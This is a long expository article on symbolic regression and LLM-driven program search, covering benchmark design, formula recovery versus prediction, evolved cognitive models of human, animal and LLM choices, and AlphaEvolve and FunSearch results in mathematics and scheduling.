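*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) applied the same idea to a data set from the *Feynman Lectures*. The data follow the bell curve of the normal distribution, e^(−x²/2) / √(2π), without noise. The exhaustive search found the best formula with seven nodes, which has two constants, 0.39894231 and 0.60653063. These are 1/√(2π) and e^(−1/2) to within a ten-millionth, so the search had found the bell curve, which takes seven nodes in this form:

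```
0.39894231 × 0.60653063^(x × x)
```

The next table compares it with some other formulas, using nine evenly spaced values of x from 1 to 3.

| Formula | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.084 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.244^x | 3 | 0.987 |
| 0.867 × 0.316^x − 0.029 | 7 | 0.9975 |
| 0.39894231 × 0.60653063^(x × x) | 7 | 1.0000 |

The best three-node formula that uses only arithmetic and powers is 0.244^x. It scores at most 0.013 below a black-box model, whose score can't exceed 1. A seven-node formula is exactly right, so limiting formulas to that size doesn't lower the score.

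Suppose a search returns the third formula, whose R² is 0.0025 below a perfect score. The search causes the whole shortfall, because the right formula is no longer than the third. The difference in R² is small, but the typical error is about 0.004 for the third formula and less than a ten-millionth for the fourth.

Real searches can miss the best formula. On the bell-curve data in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, the programs compared with the exhaustive search found the best formulas at small sizes. At larger sizes they typically returned worse ones, with squared errors that could be many orders of magnitude larger. On real measurements of the universe's expansion, PySR matched the exhaustive search up to size 6 and improved little at larger sizes.

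#### The limits of trying everything

Exhaustive search is only possible for short formulas, because the number of candidates grows quickly with formula size and with every extra column. Fong and Motani's fronts therefore can't show how well a formula of 30 or 50 nodes could predict.

A lay summary of *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms* says the targets come "with some caveats". Two clear ones are that the best formula depends on which operations the search allows, and that fitting the constants numerically doesn't guarantee the best values. The second is probably minor, since Fong and Motani tried eight fitting methods and got very similar results.

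The fronts also leave out the black-box score. That score was unnecessary for the bell curve because its data contain no noise. On noisy data, even the true law scores below 1, so measuring how much accuracy a short equation loses requires comparing its score with that of a good black-box model on the same rows.

Other researchers use exhaustive results to measure how quickly a search succeeds. For example, *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) limits formulas to a size of 10 or 12 and counts how many a search has to try before it comes close to the best possible one.

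### Predicting well and recovering the law

The third formula in the bell-curve table predicts well between 1 and 3 but is the wrong law. At x = 0, it gives 0.838, while the true value is 0.399. At x = 3, it is slightly negative, which is impossible for a probability density. A test that uses only rows between 1 and 3 would hardly reveal these errors.

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ERBench* that a search meant for scientific discovery should have to recover known formulas. Testing it on inputs outside the training range helps, but may not be enough. Their example is x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 these are 10,000 and about 10,004.6, so even 1% noise would hide the difference, although the logarithm could matter a great deal to a scientist.

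ERBench and SRBench both count a formula as recovered if it differs from the true one only by an added or multiplied constant. 362.4 × a^1.5 would count as recovering Kepler's law, but 362.4 × a^1.5054 would not, even though it fits Kepler's table better.

Operon, the best predictor in 2021, found many formulas with nearly perfect scores on the 130 tables generated from known formulas, but it rarely found the known formula itself. AI Feynman came last at prediction, yet on the same tables it found the exact formula 53% of the time when the data had no noise. The next best method found it 27% of the time. With more than 1% noise, four other methods found it more often than AI Feynman.

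Some researchers use a looser test and count a run as solved if R² is above 0.999. RASR passed on 99.3% of runs on one set of noise-free problems, compared with 86.4% for Operon. With 10% noise, RASR passed on 65.0% and Operon on 5.0%. An equation can predict this accurately and still be the wrong law. For example, the quadratic curve through Kepler's figures for Earth, Jupiter and Saturn has an R² of 0.9998 on all six planets, but it gives Mercury a year of −23 days.

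#### Kepler's law in the 2025 test

The 2025 edition of SRBench shows how far apart the two goals can be. For Kepler's six planets, Aldeia and colleagues list the following as the formula on the Pareto front closest to the accepted law. Its R² rounds to 1.00:

```
1.98 × tanh(0.66 × a − 0.56) + 0.78
```

The function tanh levels off as its input grows, so according to this formula, a planet's year stops getting longer beyond a certain distance. Both a and the result are on a standardized scale. If that scale comes from all six planets, the longest year the formula can give is about 13,400 days, while Neptune's actual year is about 60,190 days.

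PySR took part in this test, and in Cranmer's own test it had found Kepler's law in all five runs. One likely reason for the difference is the preparation of the data. Aldeia and colleagues standardized every column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Kepler's law then becomes

```
c1 × (a + c2)^1.5 − c3
```

which has nine nodes instead of five and three constants to fit. Standardizing often helps prediction, but it can hide a simple law. Across all 12 scientific data sets, only one method recovered an accepted law exactly. It was ITEA, which found Leavitt's law relating the brightness of certain stars to how quickly they pulsate.

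#### When recovery fails

Kahlmeyer and colleagues built ERBench to find out when symbolic regression fails to recover a formula. It has 10,000 public formulas for developers to practise on and a secret set for testing. The tests vary the number of variables, the formula length, the noise level, and the number and location of the data points.

On the Feynman equations, each of the tested searches recovered fewer formulas as the formulas got longer. Recovery also depended on where the data points lay. For the function e^x − x³, shifting the range of x slightly changed how often two of the searches succeeded. Three neural networks trained on artificial formulas could not reliably recover even x² unless the inputs resembled their training data.

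The amount of data made less difference in a small test on 40 Feynman equations. With five data points per variable, PySR recovered 96.5% of the equations and UDFS, a type of exhaustive search, recovered all of them. PySR also reached 100% with 80 points per variable. The test favors UDFS, because the equations were short enough for it to handle and members of Kahlmeyer's team developed it.

Complete recovery is a strict standard, and a partly correct formula can still be useful. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) gives the example of a pendulum that gradually comes to rest. A scientist still learns something if the search finds only the part of the formula that describes the slowing down, or only the part that describes the swinging. ERBench therefore also measures how many pieces of the true formula appear in the answer.

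### Deriving a formula or remembering it

Language models also complicate tests of recovery, because their training text may have included the Feynman equations. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore consider publicly available formulas unsuitable for testing how well these models generalize.

They describe LLM-SRBench, from 2025, as an attempt to reduce this problem by using new and altered equations that a model is less likely to have seen. Suppose the data on planets followed this invented law:

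```
T = 365.25 × a^1.5 × (1 + 0.1 × a)
```

A model would have to use the data to do well, because one that recognized the column names and applied Kepler's law from memory would predict a year for Saturn only about half as long as the data show.

The alteration has to change the form of the law. If it only changed the exponent from 1.5 to 1.6, a model could recall Kepler's formula and the evaluator could fit the new exponent, so the system would recover the altered law without working out its form.

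ERBench keeps its test formulas secret and generates them with a procedure that can produce new ones. A published set of altered equations may end up in the training text of later models, which would give it the same weakness as the Feynman equations. Evidence that a language model can derive an unknown law has to come from altered or secret equations.

Systems that weren't trained on textbooks can also benefit when test problems resemble their training data. Flash-ANSR, a neural network trained on artificial formulas, scored above the 0.999 mark in 89.5% of runs on the noise-free Feynman problems, compared with 78.9% for RASR. Otte and colleagues point out that Flash-ANSR's training data resembled the Feynman inputs. On the other set of problems, with 10% noise, its share fell to 41.4%, compared with 65.0% for RASR.

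For prediction alone, a memorized formula that fits new data is just as useful as a derived one.

### Which data suit equations

Equations do best where a short law holds and only a few quantities matter, as in much of physics. There, the right formula also works outside the range of the data, an advantage that tests like SRBench 2021 don't measure. A random forest trained on the lengths of the other planets' years couldn't predict Neptune's, which is longer, because a tree ensemble of this kind can't predict a value above the highest in its training data.

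Searched equations can also do well on some medical data. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis* (2025) used symbolic regression to predict the time until an event such as death. On five real data sets, it was about as accurate as black-box methods. This fits Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes, but five data sets are a small sample.

*Ab Initio Nonparametric Variable Selection for Scalable Symbolic Regression with Large p* (2025) reports that equation searches on tables with a great many columns become slow and return formulas too complicated to interpret. Its method first selects the columns that matter. RASR accepts at most 11 input columns and 2,048 rows, and these limits lowered its accuracy on four of the 12 tables in the 2025 test.

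A scientific subject doesn't guarantee a short formula, either. *Call for Action* reports that most of the 12 equation searches tested on 28 data sets from cosmology and particle astrophysics performed poorly. *cp3-bench* (2024), by the test's creators, warns that real cosmological data can involve very complex physics and several dependent variables, and that standard benchmarks contain few such data sets. A method's rank on SRBench may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on cosmological data.

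## Do searched programs predict behaviour as well as neural networks?

The 2025 edition of SRBench compared equations only with other equations. Researchers who study how people and animals learn have compared programs with neural networks. They fit both to the same series of choices, then score each on choices held back from the fitting.

The choices usually come from a bandit task, in which a person or animal picks repeatedly between options whose rewards vary. A model has to predict each pick from the earlier picks and rewards. Psychologists have written such models by hand for decades, and a standard one looks roughly like this:

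```
def model(choice, reward, values):
    values[choice] += rate * (reward - values[choice])
    return softmax(strength * values), values
```

The first line inside the function moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards the reward it just gave. If two options both start at 0.5 and the rate is 0.2, a reward of 1 from the left option raises its value to 0.6. The softmax function then turns the values into probabilities. With a strength of 5, the probability of choosing left again is 62%. Fitting the model to a person means finding the rate and strength that best predict that person's choices.

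Like the hand-written model, a recurrent neural network takes the latest choice and reward, along with a memory of earlier ones, and returns probabilities and an updated memory. The hand-written model's memory is one value per option, which a reader can interpret. A network may store 128 unnamed numbers and use about 50,000 weights to update them. Since both models get the same information in the same order, a difference in their scores comes mostly from how they process it.

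The usual score is the normalized likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices actually made. If those probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is the cube root of their product, or 0.54. Random guessing between three options scores 0.33. Small differences compound, so over 300 choices a model that scores 0.54 gives the whole series about 270 times the probability that a model scoring 0.53 does.

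### Programs for people, rats and flies

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch to evolve programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies in bandit tasks. For each candidate program, an inner loop fitted the constants, such as the learning rate, to each subject's choices. The resulting programs predicted behavior better than the best hand-built model for each species.

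Accounts differ on how these programs compare with neural networks. In February 2025, DeepMind posted the abstract of an earlier version, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025). It reports that a simple neural network "significantly outperformed" both the hand-built models and the programs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the work of Castro and colleagues among papers whose programs fit the data as well as neural networks. A third paper, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), lists the same work among attempts that failed to match them. All four people who wrote the second paper also co-wrote the third, so these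 conflicting accounts don't come from rival groups.

The versions used different data, which probably explains part of the conflict. The February abstract covers only rats. Each rat completed enough sessions for researchers to train a separate network on its choices. People and flies completed few, so researchers had to pool individuals' choices to train a network, which may have made the network weaker. The claims also rest on different standards. With enough data, a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant, but someone summarizing the results could reasonably call the two models equal. The 2025 programs seem to have come close to the networks without reliably matching them.

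The early searches optimized only for prediction. *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the rat experiment, reports that some of the resulting programs were "hard to parse" while others gave intriguing insights.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve instead of FunSearch, and rock-paper-scissors instead of bandit tasks. Their human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 bots. A full game lasted 300 rounds, and players scored three points for a win, zero for a tie and minus one for a loss.

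Each bot had a pattern that a player could exploit, whereas nobody can reliably beat an opponent who plays at random. Seven bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the player's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to counter them.

Wang and colleagues then had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B) play the same bots under similar conditions. Each model played 20 games against each bot, making 90,000 choices per model. Newer models have since surpassed all four.

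AlphaEvolve searched for a separate program to predict the next move of each of the five players (people in general, and the four models). Each search began with a program that gives each move a probability of one third. The searches used half of the games, and the scores below come from the other half.

| Player | Best program compared with the network | Opponent's moves tracked by the simplest good program |
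|---|---|---|
| People | about equal | how often it plays each move |
| GPT OSS 120B | about equal | how often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | better | which move follows which |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | better | which move follows which |
| GPT 5.1 | better | which move follows each pair of moves |

The programs also beat a hand-built model from behavioral game theory on all five data sets, even though that model learned separately from each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds.

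Wang and colleagues think the network lost on three data sets because it overfitted. If so, more games might narrow the gap or reverse it. They also report the best of three attempts for every method, which favors any method whose results vary more from one attempt to the next.

#### Choosing the simplest program that predicts well

AlphaEvolve's second objective in this study was to keep the programs simple. Wang and colleagues measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work a programmer needs to understand a piece of code. The search therefore returned a Pareto front, as PySR does for equations. Many programs on the front predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity.

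To choose one, they took every program on the front that scored within 0.005 of the best likelihood and kept the simplest. Here is how the rule works on some invented figures:

| Program | Likelihood | Halstead effort | Above 0.462 − 0.005 = 0.457? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.462 | 90,000 | yes |
| B | 0.459 | 30,000 | yes |
| C | 0.458 | 12,000 | yes |
| D | 0.450 | 4,000 | no |

The rule selects C, which takes less than a seventh of the effort of A and scores 0.4 percentage points lower. Unlike PySR's default rule, it picks the lowest-effort program on the front that meets the cutoff. It applies the cutoff to scores on the held-out games, so those scores slightly overstate how well the selected program predicts.

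The rule limits how much accuracy readers give up. On the human data, the best program and the network were about equally accurate, so the simplest good program can't be much less accurate than either.

#### What the programs show about opponent modeling

The five selected programs share two parts. One learns how well each move has been rewarded, and the other maintains a model of the opponent to forecast the next move. The programs differ mainly in the size of the opponent model (see the last column of the results table).

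The simplest bot shows why the size matters. Nine times in ten, it follows rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Over a long game it plays each move about a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A three-by-three table of which move follows which soon shows that paper usually follows rock.

People do beat this bot. Their program can account for that because its first part records how well each move has done after every combination of moves in the previous round. With 27 entries, that table probably takes longer to become useful, which would fit the win rates. People improved more slowly than the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1, but they ended at a similar level against the bots with fixed rules.

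The programs for the language models also learn from moves they didn't make, by working out what those moves would have earned, while the program for people learns only from the move it played.

Wang and colleagues refitted the constants in each program to the other players' data. The program for people predicted the language models worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the program for people did. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. A language model summarized the other programs on the front and found an opponent model in most of those that fitted people or Gemini 2.5 Pro well, so the opponent model isn't specific to the one program selected.

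Still, Wang and colleagues offer the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that people or language models choose their moves this way. Most people had played only one game, so the study fitted one set of constants to all of them. The result describes an average player, and an expert might well track more than the program does. The study also covers a single game. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash's program fell from 0.491 to 0.462. They call this a relatively minor decline, though it is almost six times the margin they used to choose the program. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new games were harder to predict.

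All four authors worked at Google during the study, and Google makes both AlphaEvolve and the Gemini models, as their paper discloses.

### DataDIVER: fit first, simplify later

DataDIVER, which Kasenberg and colleagues described in a preprint in May 2026, also uses AlphaEvolve but pursues the two objectives one after the other. The first stage searches for the best predictions and ignores complexity. The second starts from the first stage's Pareto front and simplifies programs without letting their scores fall below a set floor. This order lets the search explore complicated programs before it starts to shorten them.

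The study covers five data sets. People chose among four options worth 1 to 100 points, rats chose between two ports, and flies chose between two odors. Monkeys chose among three images, and a new image occasionally replaced one of them. In the fifth task, a rat's choice led by chance to one of two intermediate outcomes, and that outcome determined the odds of a reward.

The next table gives the results of the first stage in percentage points of normalized likelihood, for subjects that the search had not used.

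| Data set | Program's lead over the hand-built model | Program's lead over the network |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

On average, the programs and the networks predicted behaviour about equally well. This test is a little stricter than the one for rock-paper-scissors, because the average of three program searches is compared with the best network.

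The monkey result deserves the least weight. The network did worse there than even the hand-built model, probably because the data set was small. In the other comparisons, the programs narrowly beat the networks twice, tied once and lost once by a larger margin.

The program predicted the human data less accurately than the network, even though its constants could differ from person to person while the network used the same weights for everyone. A network can partly make up for shared weights by picking up a person's habits from earlier choices. The program still closed about 87% of the gap between the hand-built model and the network.

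#### The price of a program people can read

The programs that matched the networks are hard to read. On average, they had 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the hand-built models and 2.7 times as many lines. Kasenberg and colleagues describe one as thoroughly commented, with recognizable variable names, but highly repetitive and "overwhelmingly long". At this stage, the answer to Breiman is that code can predict as well as a black box when it doesn't have to be short.

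In the second stage, the researchers set three floors between the score of the hand-built model and that of the best program. If these were 0.500 and 0.560, the floors would be:

| Floor | Share of the gain kept | Minimum score | Average effort compared with the first stage | How readable the researchers found the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.554 | 30% | often not fully understandable |
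| Medium | 75% | 0.545 | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| Low | 50% | 0.530 | 9.8% | readily understandable |

At the low floor, the programs were even simpler than the experts' hand-built models, with about 60% of the Halstead effort of those models. Across both stages, 54 of the 58 evolved programs predicted significantly better than the hand-built models, so a program can be both simpler and more accurate than the experts' models.

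Readable programs seem to predict only slightly worse than the network on some data, but substantially worse on human choices. On the human data, the low floor is about 2.9 points below the best program, which is 0.9 points below the network, so a program at the floor would trail the network by nearly 4 points. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.5 points for rats in the two-step task and 0.1 for flies. These are rough figures based on average gains, and a simplified program can score above its floor.

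The researchers who built the system graded the programs' readability themselves, and they know this kind of model extremely well. Someone outside the field might find the medium programs harder to read than they did.

Some behavior may need only a simple model, whether a program or a neural network. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four memory units often predict choices better than classical models of learning. This suggests that predicting such choices doesn't always require many small influences. Researchers can also inspect a network with only one or two units by plotting how the units' values change after each choice.

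#### Predictions checked in existing data

A program can score well without revealing anything new about behavior, so Kasenberg and colleagues looked for unusual predictions in the programs and checked them against the human data.

One came from how the programs update the value of the option just chosen. The hand-built model moves the value gradually, so high rewards from earlier choices still count in its favor. The programs could just as well overwrite the old value with the latest reward, although at first reading they appeared to update it gradually too. The researchers found this by automatically removing one operation at a time and rescoring the result. The values of the other options drift towards the recent average.

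Suppose someone picks option A twice and receives 80 points, then 60. Under the overwriting rule, A is now worth 60, whatever the first reward was. But the 80 raises the recent average, which makes the other options look better. So the latest reward should encourage people to stay with A, while earlier rewards should encourage them to switch. The hand-built model predicts that earlier rewards will also encourage staying.

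The data supported the programs. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, and rewards from two to ten choices back made them less likely to.

Models of this kind often include a habit of repeating recent choices, which builds up over a run of identical picks and fades gradually. In two of the evolved programs, the habit could drop to zero after a single different pick. Standard models predict that the longer the run, the more likely people are to return to that option after one switch. The programs also predicted that this would stop being true for long runs. In the data, the chance of returning rose for runs of up to about five picks and then fell.

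These checks used the same data set that the search had learned from. They show that the patterns exist in that data and that the hand-built model misses them, but they don't show that other people would behave the same way. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) used a different system, AutoCog, in which language models propose theories as programs and design experiments to tell them apart. It found that people become less sensitive to a cue as its value grows, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

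For the monkeys, eight of the nine simplified programs kept interest in new images separate from the value of rewards. Earlier models added a bonus to a new image's reward value, and the bonus faded at the same rate as other rewards. Those models underestimated how often monkeys tried a new image at first. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest looking for separate brain signals for novelty and reward, which would be a much stronger test of the idea than another comparison of scores. Like Wang and colleagues, they regard their programs as hypotheses that may not match how the brain works.

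### Programs that predict for the wrong reason

A program can also predict choices well by using information that the person didn't have. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system, DisCo, that guards against this. Before scoring a program, DisCo changes the data from later rounds and checks that the program's current prediction stays the same. It also bans negative list indices, because `data[-1]` in Python means the last entry, so a program could use the experiment's final result to make its first prediction.

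DisCo matters for any comparison with a network because a program that can read the data it is supposed to predict could win unfairly. DataDIVER and the rock-paper-scissors study prevent this differently, by giving the program only one round at a time.

Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on human data for planning, learning and memory. They scored models by BIC, which penalizes each extra fitted constant; lower scores are better. DisCo beat the hand-built models on all three tasks. In its best setups, it averaged 221 against 255 for planning and 52 against 62 for memory. Each run tried only 200 programs, written by a fairly small open model. For learning and memory, searches that started from scratch did better than those that started from the standard model, which suggests that starting from an established theory can make a search less effective.

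These scores don't measure how much predictable behavior the programs still miss. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) estimates this by using the predictions of Centaur, a large neural network trained on human experiments, to approximate how much of people's behavior any model could explain. The paper reports that programs written by a language model matched or surpassed the best hand-built models.

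Programs can also describe a single answer rather than a series of choices. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on ARC puzzles, where people infer a rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one. They gave a language model the correct program and a person's wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program produced exactly that answer. It succeeded for 49% of the 7,402 wrong answers, and the resulting programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

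This is a test of reproduction, because the language model is given the answer before it writes the program. Often more than one program works. Among the mistakes that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, the median was two different programs per wrong grid. For example, one program might choose a color by a rule and another might always use green. If both produce the same wrong grid, the grid alone can't show which rule the person had in mind.

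## Does searching over code find better or worse algorithms?

Program search is one of several ways to find a new algorithm or mathematical object. A computer can also search for the object directly, researchers can train a neural network, or an expert can design a solution by hand. Another option is repeated sampling, which means asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. Program search has clearly beaten direct search on some highly structured problems, and it has improved on a number of human records, mostly by small amounts. It often does only slightly better than repeated sampling with the same budget.

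### Searching for the object itself

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set, a set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points to choose from, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possible sets at around 3^1,600. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It built the set from scratch, whereas the previous record relied on a complex combination of smaller cap sets. The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a search using a language model could make progress on an open problem.

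Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions rises. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the growth rate, or capacity, is the smallest number that cₙ^(1/n) never exceeds. Any cap set therefore gives a lower bound on the capacity. Four points in two dimensions give 4^(1/2) = 2, and the best set in six dimensions, with 112 points, gives about 2.196. FunSearch's 512 points give about 2.181, so this record didn't improve the bound. FunSearch improved it with admissible sets, the lists of vectors used to combine small cap sets into large ones.

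| Admissible set used | Capacity is at least |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result, found with a solver | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 792 vectors | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, 3,003 vectors, symmetric | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, 237,984 vectors, symmetric | 2.2202 |

The small gain compounds. Over 1,000 dimensions, growing by a factor of 2.2202 per dimension instead of 2.2180 makes the set about 2.7 times as large. The true capacity could still be much higher, since the best upper bound is 2.756.

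The solver that produced the earlier record searched for the vectors directly. A solver of this kind failed to build sets of several sizes that FunSearch could build.

The symmetry that people noticed in FunSearch's code helps explain why searching for programs worked better. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the full sets of 792 vectors have this symmetry, but three of the five runs found a full set, and each of the three found a symmetric one. A symmetric set takes less code to describe, so the preference for short programs led the search to this rare kind of solution.

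FunSearch had similar success with a problem about noisy communication. Suppose an alphabet has 11 symbols arranged in a circle, and a listener may confuse each symbol with its neighbors. The task is to list as many four-symbol words as possible without including any two that the listener could confuse. The best earlier list had 748 words, and FunSearch found one with 754. For nine symbols, one program a couple of lines long matched the best known results for every word length from three to seven.

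Direct search does better when a computer can score candidates very quickly. A call to a language model takes far longer than moving one point or changing one number, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the "sheer brute-force advantage" of traditional methods can be hard to overcome. To address this, they used AlphaEvolve's search mode, in which each program it writes runs a fast direct search. Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results therefore come from combining the two methods.

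### Trained neural networks

Two DeepMind systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaTensor used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, while AlphaEvolve evolved code. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the school method needs 64 multiplications and Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for real and complex numbers.

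AlphaEvolve also improved the best known result for 13 other matrix sizes, according to Novikov and colleagues. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 63. It only matched the record for two 3 × 3 or two 5 × 5 matrices.

Comparing AlphaEvolve with AlphaTensor isn't a controlled test of code against neural networks, because AlphaTensor dates from 2022 and AlphaEvolve had newer language models and several more years of published results. Novikov and colleagues don't credit AlphaTensor with any of the 14 records that AlphaEvolve broke, so other methods had already caught up with AlphaTensor on those sizes. The difference in range is clearer, since AlphaEvolve has worked on dozens of problems. Davis writes that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because its researchers couldn't extend it to other problems.

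Davis also doubts that the 48-multiplication method has much practical value. It uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. For real matrices the count is therefore between 50 and 144, which is worse than Strassen's 49. For complex matrices the method does save multiplications, and the saving grows with matrix size. If a program splits two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices into blocks and applies the method at every level, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's. The best algorithms in theory need far fewer still for very large matrices, but they are too cumbersome to use.

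### Human experts

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%. Some of the matches may be on problems where no better result is possible. Most of the improvements in the following table are very small.

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Change |
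|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.17% |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |
| Sums and differences of finite sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |

Small gains can be important in mathematics, but Davis questions how much mathematicians learn from these. For the touching spheres, he notes that the known upper limit is 868, so one extra sphere closes 0.36% of the gap. He suspects the two earlier papers that reached 592 were more interesting, because one did so by studying geometric symmetries and the other by extending a general optimization method.

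Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of their 67 problems, improved on it in several and didn't reach it in others. They say human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with more traditional computational or theoretical methods. They think the main advantage is that one team can work through many problems without much expert supervision for each.

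Their examples support both parts of this assessment. One problem was to find a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, with as few points as possible. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set that matched a published one except in a three-dimensional slice, although the researchers hadn't given it the paper. They think someone could have found the set by conventional trial and error, but that it would have taken a very long time.

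On another problem, about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032. The researchers had told it about a method from earlier work. Damek Davis (not the critic quoted above) then tried various other optimization methods and couldn't improve on the result. So conventional methods might have produced some of AlphaEvolve's gains, but evidently they couldn't easily have produced all of them.

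Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, when the obstacle was the effort needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

#### Bin packing and Google's data centers

For bin packing, the human-designed baseline is BestFit, the standard rule. The table shows how many extra bins each rule used beyond a lower bound on the number needed, as a share of that bound.

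| Lists of items | BestFit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, shortest lists | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, longest lists | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated workloads, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated workloads, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On the last kind of list, if the lower bound were 10,000 bins, BestFit would use 10,379 and FunSearch's rule would use 10,003. The result doesn't depend on one lucky run. On simulated lists of 10,000 items, the rules from ten runs used an average of 0.44% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.90% for BestFit.

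FunSearch's rules beat BestFit, but FunSearch evolved them on lists similar to the test lists, while BestFit is a general rule. A person who studied the same lists might also have beaten BestFit, and Herrmann and Pallez have since written rules by hand that beat evolved ones.

Google's scheduling rule is the main example of evolved code in daily use. By May 2025, Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, had used the rule found by AlphaEvolve for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues, who developed AlphaEvolve, say the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Davis found this impressive but thought Google had published too little for outsiders to evaluate it. The announcement also includes no score for a neural network doing the same job, which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli thought might have performed better. We therefore can't tell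 from the 0.7% figure whether engineers gave up any performance to get readable code.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published further results, again as the developer's own account. They report that AlphaEvolve reduced unnecessary writing to disk in Google's Spanner database by 20%. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve routing efficiency by 10.4% over its already heavily optimized solutions. These results suggest that evolved code is useful in many places, but Google sells the service, and a list of successes doesn't show how often it fails.

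### Repeated sampling at the same cost

The simplest alternative to evolution is to give a language model the same prompt many times and keep the program with the best score. FunSearch's researchers tested this by switching evolution off, and the system never found the set of 3,003 vectors. The comparison seems fair because both versions generated about the same number of programs, but their costs could still have differed.

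#### Counting tokens instead of programs

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how many tokens evolutionary search and independent sampling use per program. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. In an evolutionary search, the prompt contains earlier programs and gets longer as they grow. Each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent sample, which had only the task description in its prompt. At 30,000 tokens per evolved program and 5,000 per independent sample, 30 million tokens would produce 1,000 evolved programs or 6,000 independent samples.

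The study ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. It compared them with 8,000 independently sampled programs per task from the same model, GPT-5 mini. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
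|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
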